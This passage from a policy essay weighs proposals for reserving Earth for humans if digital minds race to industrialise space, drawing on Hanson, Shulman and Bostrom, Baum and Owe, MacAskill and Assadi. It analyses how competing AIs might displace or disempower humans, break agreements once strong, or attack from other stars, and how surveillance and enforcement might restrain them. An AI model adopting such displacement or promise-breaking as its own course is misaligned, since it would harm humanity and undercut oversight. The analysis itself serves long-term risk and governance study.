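Restraint could slow the other 990 and let the careless ten take a larger share. With a month's delay, the ten would still have only about 1.1 per cent of the swarm, but with three years' delay they would have about 19 per cent and would warm Earth by more than 17 K. Redwood Research similarly expects that rapid industrial growth would happen if even some AIs wanted it, unless the others fought them or all of them coordinated.

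### Farmers and foragers

In an essay against enslaving digital minds, Hanson predicts that if they were free to work and live as they chose, their economy would grow far faster than ours has. He expects selection to push their cultures away from human ones, and those cultures to quickly dominate the world. He does not expect this to lead digital minds to kill all biological humans, and he finds it inexplicable that some people think it soon would.

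A reader objected that a culture shaped by so much competition would not let weaker people keep useful resources. Hanson replied that industrial societies now dominate the world but have not exterminated traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all hunter-gatherers.

The reader answered that until very recently, farmers exterminated foragers wherever they reached them. Foragers survived mainly in places that were hard to reach or had little value for farming. If so, the precedent suggests humans would be safe only in places digital minds could not easily reach or did not want.

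Earth would be very easy to reach at the start of a race, and it would hold the competitors' first factories and power plants. Once most industry had moved into space, competitors might not find Earth worth using. They could become interested in it again if they used up the other rocky planets.

Another reader asked why digital minds would treat humans as industrial societies treat farmers, rather than as people treat animals that live on valuable land. In a related exchange, Hanson said he regards AIs as our descendants rather than strangers from another continent, because we will make and teach them. A critic replied that this might make the first generation kind, but ten generations of intense selection could undo that, and a single greedy lineage might be enough to take everything.

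Digital minds might also displace humans without wanting to harm them. One commenter expected them to need far fewer resources than biological minds, and thought ordinary market forces could therefore drive humans to extinction unless digital minds subsidised the biosphere. Farmers sometimes displaced foragers in a similar way, by clearing the land where the foragers hunted.

Even the foragers who survived generally kept only a small part of the land their ancestors had used, and most came under the laws of the states around them. If humans fared as well as those foragers, some would still live on Earth, but humans would no longer control it.

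## Rules that could reserve Earth for humans

Competitors that would not choose to spare Earth might still do so if someone could enforce a rule requiring it. Several writers have proposed ways to divide space between humans and digital minds. They have thought much more about what humans should receive than about who would stop a competitor from taking it back.

### Whether a share of resources secures a place

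Shulman and Bostrom consider how humans might share resources with "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Many digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, since they might live well on much less energy than a human body needs. Humans would die out if super-beneficiaries took everything, but there would be far less well-being than there could be if humans did. Shulman and Bostrom prefer to give 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

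If humans kept a ten-thousandth of all wealth and digital minds received the rest, someone who cared only about total well-being would find the outcome about 99.99 per cent as good as leaving humans with nothing. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be over 90 per cent as desirable as humans having everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth that the human share would far exceed what humanity owns today. Both sides would therefore do well to give up a chance of taking everything in return for better odds of this division.

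However, the division does not mention Earth, and whether a 0.01 per cent share would cover the planet depends on what people are dividing. That share of the Sun's light is about 220,000 times as much as Earth receives. But the same share of the planets' total mass is only about 4.5 per cent of Earth's mass, which is less than Mercury's. The same share of the reachable galaxies is about two million galaxies, which would make humans immensely rich but give them no claim to Earth.

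An agreement could solve this by letting humans choose Earth as the first part of their share. It would also need to restrict sales, because if each person owned a piece of Earth and could sell it, digital minds could buy the planet bit by bit. Secure ownership alone would not keep Earth habitable, because a swarm owned by others would still heat the planet. The agreement would therefore also have to guarantee Earth's sunlight and limit the heat that others sent towards it.

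Shulman and Bostrom's own reasoning could also justify a smaller share for humans. They point out that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce. They still think a privilege for humans could be defensible as a compromise between moral views, and compare it to the protection people give to other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

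Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement would be harder to maintain once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. One approach would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and design their successors to want the same. This would work only if nobody could mass-produce minds with other aims. They also recognise that some people would object to engineering a mind so that it consents.

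### Walling off Earth or the solar system

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short forum post, proposes reserving a place for humans instead of a share. Its author assumes that humans keep control of AI and decide what should fill the universe, but worries that people will insist on a future full of biological humans because they fear for their own lives, even if something stranger would be better. A promise to reserve Earth or the solar system for humans forever would remove that fear and help people think clearly about the rest of the universe. Reserving the whole solar system would take up one star system out of perhaps 10²⁴.

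In a race to settle space, it would matter a great deal whether a rule reserved only Earth or the whole solar system. The post treats the two as almost equal in size, which is reasonable when dividing a universe. But if the rule reserved only Earth, competitors could still dismantle Mercury and build a swarm around the Sun, and humans would depend on the builders to let sunlight reach Earth and direct heat away from it.

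Reserving the whole solar system would prevent this, but competitors would then have to build at another star. Even the nearest would take eight and a half years to reach at half the speed of light. A competitor that broke the rule and built at the Sun could get years ahead of those that obeyed it. If both sides' collectors doubled every eight months, a lead of eight and a half years would mean about thirteen extra doublings, or nearly 7,000 times as many collectors. The larger reserve would therefore be safer for humans while it lasted, but competitors would have a much stronger reason to break it.

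The post proposes a reserve for "humans and humans only", but if that rule excluded every digital mind, it would also exclude the guards most capable of defending the reserve.

Baum and Owe (2022) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They begin by imagining that people find a genie that will grant one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but cannot do any moral reasoning. People would have to decide whether to replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant respect, knowing that everyone would die. Baum and Owe suggest preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life on Earth, and "radically optimizing" everything else, which means rearranging it to have as much moral value as possible.

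Neither side would lose much, since preserving even the whole Milky Way would leave almost all of the reachable universe to transform. People who might otherwise go to war over how to use the technology could perhaps all accept the plan. It would also provide some insurance, since Earth would remain if an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the universe with something worthless, such as smiley faces.

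Baum and Owe consider several objections:

- People who want the most moral value possible could argue that Earth should be transformed too. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this and say they cannot definitively reject it.
- Others might want to preserve all of space, including its lifeless parts, because natural processes are valuable in themselves. Baum and Owe doubt that this value would usually outweigh the good that could replace it.
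- Humans and the new beings might both gain from living together. Baum and Owe reply that Earth would not then be substantially preserved, and that beings who might enjoy humans as pets might enjoy Earth even more as a wildlife preserve.
- If the future could contain infinite value, adding or removing Earth's value would leave the total infinite, so standard mathematics might not favour any plan over another. Baum and Owe leave this problem unsolved.

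The comparison with a wildlife preserve shows how a plan could save Earth without leaving humans in control, since wardens rather than animals run a preserve. Baum and Owe admit in a footnote that their insurance would not work if the boundary itself failed. The genie example obscures this danger because the genie is a single, obedient power that has no rivals and would never cross a boundary it had been told to respect.

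Baum and Owe do not specify where the boundary would be. A sphere around Earth and the Moon would not be enough, because Earth's sunlight comes from outside it. The reserve would have to include the cone of space between the Sun and Earth, and it would still need limits on heat from beyond the boundary. They expect the transformation of space to begin just outside the reserve, because that is the nearest available place. The earliest construction would therefore also be the most likely to affect Earth.

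They also describe a version that divides the rest of space into wedges, one for each faction. They propose this so that the factions don't have to agree on a single set of values, but it might also make a reserve easier to enforce. A faction promised a wedge would risk losing it by attacking Earth, at least while the others were close enough to take it away.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

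The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already governs what states may do in space. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of it by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Article IX requires states to have due regard to one another's interests and to avoid harming Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter.

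None of these articles reserves sunlight for Earth. A state that built a swarm could say it was only using the Sun, and others could reply that taking all the light amounts to appropriation by use. Article IX's rule on extraterrestrial matter might cover dust falling to Earth from a broken swarm, but it would not cover shade or waste heat. Against those, people on Earth would have to rely on the much vaguer duty of due regard.

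The treaty is also weak against a competitor in a hurry. It set up no court or police force, and Article XVI lets a state withdraw on one year's notice. The treaty is an agreement among states, so a group of digital minds that answered to no government could claim it had never agreed to its terms.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes ways to supplement the treaty, though MacAskill warns that he has not examined them deeply. He says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive position on private extraction. Governments could ban certain uses or require several countries to approve them. They could also make non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States has agreed with its partners in space. MacAskill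 thinks these ideas could prove popular if governments discussed them seriously. He presumes that governments don't do so because they think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely.

A conditional rule might be easier to accept, since governments could agree to it now without giving anything up. MacAskill suggests that limits on space resources might take effect only if AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The second condition would leave little time to act. If Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every year, it would catch up in less than seven years, or in less than seven months if it doubled every month. Governments would need inspectors and some means of enforcement ready before the condition was met.

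MacAskill also proposes that new laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. The clause could exempt missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks few people would object to it today. However, it would protect distant stars more directly than Earth, because a competitor could obey it while dismantling Mercury. A clause to protect Earth would have to cover the Sun's light and the heat from collectors.

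He wants many new rules to be explicitly temporary, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. A law might expire after 20 years unless governments renewed it. His example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

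This approach suits decisions about distant galaxies better than the protection of Earth. If a space economy started at the same size as Earth's and doubled every year, it would be about a million times as large when a 20-year law came up for renewal, and humans would have very little bargaining power. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. If that amount equaled 20 years of experience for minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, the law would last about a week. Negotiators could avoid the problem by making the limits on using space temporary and the protection of Earth permanent.

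The table compares the proposals and the existing treaty. Some entries in the last column are inferences from each proposal's purpose.

| Proposal | What humans would keep | Who would enforce it | When it must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's division | 0.01 per cent of resources, but no particular place | Perhaps a large majority of digital minds designed to support it | Before digital minds outnumber and outpace humans |
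| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the solar system | Not stated | Before humans decide what should fill the rest of the universe |
| Baum and Owe's plan | Earth and its surroundings, shared with other life | Whoever controls the technology that transforms the rest | Before anyone transforms the space near Earth |
| Outer Space Treaty | No reserve, only a ban on states taking territory in space | Each state, for itself and its companies | In force since 1967 |
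| Forethought's conditional limits | No reserve, but more time before anyone takes space resources | The governments that agreed to them | Before rapid AI progress or rapid growth in space |

### The decisive period

Hanson argues that coordination matters most during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. At first, people at home can still punish anyone who leaves against their wishes. The era ends when growth and innovation near Earth have slowed, and enough colonists with varied aims are so far away, and moving so fast, that nobody at home can threaten or reward them. To keep control for longer (Hanson imagines a million years), a strong central government would have to make sure that nearly all colonists had the same aims and stopped their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves from changing.

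A rule about Earth would have an earlier deadline, because it would have to be in force before industry on the ground overheated the planet and before anyone had enough power in space to ignore the rule. Both could happen before the first launch to another star.

But the deadline for controlling the frontier would not apply to Earth. A government that had lost all influence over distant colonists could still police the solar system's planets, which are only light-hours away. So humans could keep Earth even if they failed to stop a race across the galaxy, as long as somebody continued to enforce the rule in the solar system.

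Colonists who had escaped might eventually come back, though. Hanson expects a developed system to repel invaders easily, but humans would have that advantage only with industry near Earth to supply the defence. If they kept the solar system as an undeveloped park and used no more power than they do today, settlers who captured all the light of a Sun-like star would have more than ten trillion times as much power. If guards near Earth controlled 1 per cent of the Sun's light, the settlers would have only 100 times as much.

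Long-range weapons would be harder to stop. At half the speed of light, a one-kilogram projectile has as much energy as more than three million tonnes of TNT. A Sun-like star gives off enough energy in one second to launch about 27 million tonnes at that speed, if none of the energy is wasted. If the projectiles came from Proxima Centauri, people on Earth would see the launch about four years before impact. At 0.99 of the speed of light, the warning time would be about fifteen days, and a laser beam would arrive without warning.

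Attackers from another star could therefore defeat a rule that depended entirely on control near Earth. They would need a reason to attack, however, since wrecking the planet would not give them its resources. They might want to destroy a potential rival, and a guard that controlled much of the Sun's light would look far more like a rival than a planet of humans would. The guard would make an invasion less likely to succeed but could also give others more reason to attack. But nobody could attack from another star until they had reached it and built an industry there, so in the early years the main threat would come from competitors still in the solar system.

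### Forbidding departure or permitting it

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts a struggle between a central government that wants to prevent expansion and rebels who want to escape. He notes that human organisations have grown steadily larger, and expects a strong world government within a few centuries. This government might manage economic competition, limit population growth, and try to keep people's values from drifting. His argument about our own future does not depend on the essay's speculation about aliens and UFOs.

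Independent colonies would threaten all of this. They could let their populations grow without limit, adopt different values and outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of those who run the central government. Distant colonies would be hard to control, because waiting for Earth's approval would delay every decision by years. One of Hanson's readers asked why a governor and garrison 25 light-years away would obey orders when reinforcements would take generations to arrive.

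Hanson therefore thinks the government might simply ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. But a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo the ban. If, for illustration, the chance of an escape were one in 10,000 each year, the ban would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000 years. Any steady risk, however small, would eventually defeat the ban. Another reader pointed out that North Korea has the strictest limits on emigration of any country, yet by the reader's count thousands of people still escape each year.

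A rule that only protected Earth would not need to be so strict. A group that slipped away to another star would break a ban on settlement, but it would not harm Earth unless it returned or attacked from a distance. A government whose only aim was to keep Earth for humans could let such groups go. Their departure might even help by removing some of the most determined competitors.

Permitting departures would be dangerous if whoever launched the most or fastest craft could claim the galaxy, because each competitor would want as much of the Sun's light as it could get before launching. A government might allow departures but limit the energy and material that each group could take from the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest craft would need very little of either, so a strict limit could still allow an enormous number of launches. The limit would have to apply to every competitor,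 and the government would have to be strong enough to stop anyone who exceeded it.

A ban on departure would keep every competitor near Earth for as long as it worked. People would be safe from a launch race, but they would depend completely on the government that enforced the ban and on whoever later controlled that government.

### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines what could prevent a future decided by competition rather than human choice. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world in which competition leads to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory.

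Assadi argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of the following:

- a world government that can ban practices which give competitors an advantage
- strong coordination among many states or other groups
- a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors and still be safe

Someone who accepts this can calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future:

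P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each probability on the right is 50 per cent, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. If the three are equal, each must be under about 22 per cent to bring the minimum below 1 per cent. This is only a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. He argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs to be very confident that at least one of these protections will exist.

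The conditions are less demanding for Earth, because the protection would only have to work near the Sun. A government, an alliance or a strong defence could, in principle, keep Earth for humans while competition shaped the rest of the galaxy.

Assadi's example of a defensive advantage is the isolation of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The islanders could continue to hunt and gather without competition from farmers until ships were good enough to reach them. Earth would not have even this temporary protection from competitors based on the planet. Assadi also mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies from one another, but this would happen tens of billions of years too late to help Earth and would never separate it from the rest of the Milky Way.

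Many groups can coordinate without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

One advantage of a similar agreement about the Sun is that large swarms are hard to hide. In the illustration with two equal swarms, a month's lead was worth only about 2 per cent of the sunlight, so a competitor that secretly started building would gain little if its rivals noticed quickly and began to build too. But their own building would protect their shares of the sunlight but not Earth. To protect Earth, they would have to stop the competitor from building, perhaps by force.

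Assadi also discusses why rational groups might fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But once the stronger country has its 60 per cent, it may be strong enough to demand more, and the weaker one, expecting this, may refuse the deal. Humans would face a severe version of this problem, because a competitor that was weak when it promised to spare Earth might later become strong enough to break its promise without fear.

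Each party could deposit something valuable that it would lose if it broke the agreement. This might work only while the deposit is worth more than the party could gain by cheating, and a competitor that expected to own most of the solar system might not care about money held on Earth. The parties could also build robots together that would enforce the agreement automatically, but each would have to be sure that the others had not tampered with the design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote programs that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads properly but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

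Digital minds might trust one another more easily if they could share their code and prove that they would keep their promises. Assadi doubts that anyone should rely on this. If future AIs resemble today's machine learning systems, their code may be no easier for them to understand or change than our brains are for us.

### The price of strong central control

A world government would avoid many of these bargaining problems, since it could punish anyone who broke its rules. But a government that could keep every competitor away from Earth could also take Earth for itself. Assadi repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its people would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also cites Hanson's concern that a government without competitors might slowly decay,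 as old companies and legal systems seem to do.

If such a government decayed, its protection of Earth might end. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. After it broke up, its successor states could compete for sunlight with much better technology than humans have now.

Enforcement would also require extensive surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their main reasons are to prevent the abuse of digital minds and to control dangerous AIs, but inspections for these purposes could also reveal plans for an illegal launch. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and discard its memories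 of everything else. This could protect people's privacy, but only if they had good reason to trust the inspector and whoever controlled it.

Bostrom and Shulman think institutions to regulate dangerous AI innovations may need to exist early in the transition to advanced AI, or even before it begins. Governments would then have to design these institutions before knowing what digital minds would be like, and a mistake might be very hard to correct once they were powerful enough to do their job.

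Hanson notes that a civilisation that forbids its members to expand would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had been expanding all along. He expects such a meeting in perhaps a billion years, and thinks people might reasonably give more weight to nearer problems. A rule that reserved only Earth would largely avoid this disadvantage, because it would still allow settlement elsewhere.

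Assadi suggests that coordination among many groups may be a more promising aim than a world government. If several powers protected Earth together, none could seize it without facing the others. But each would need forces near the Sun strong enough to stop another from building, and a war between them could damage Earth even if they were all trying to protect it.
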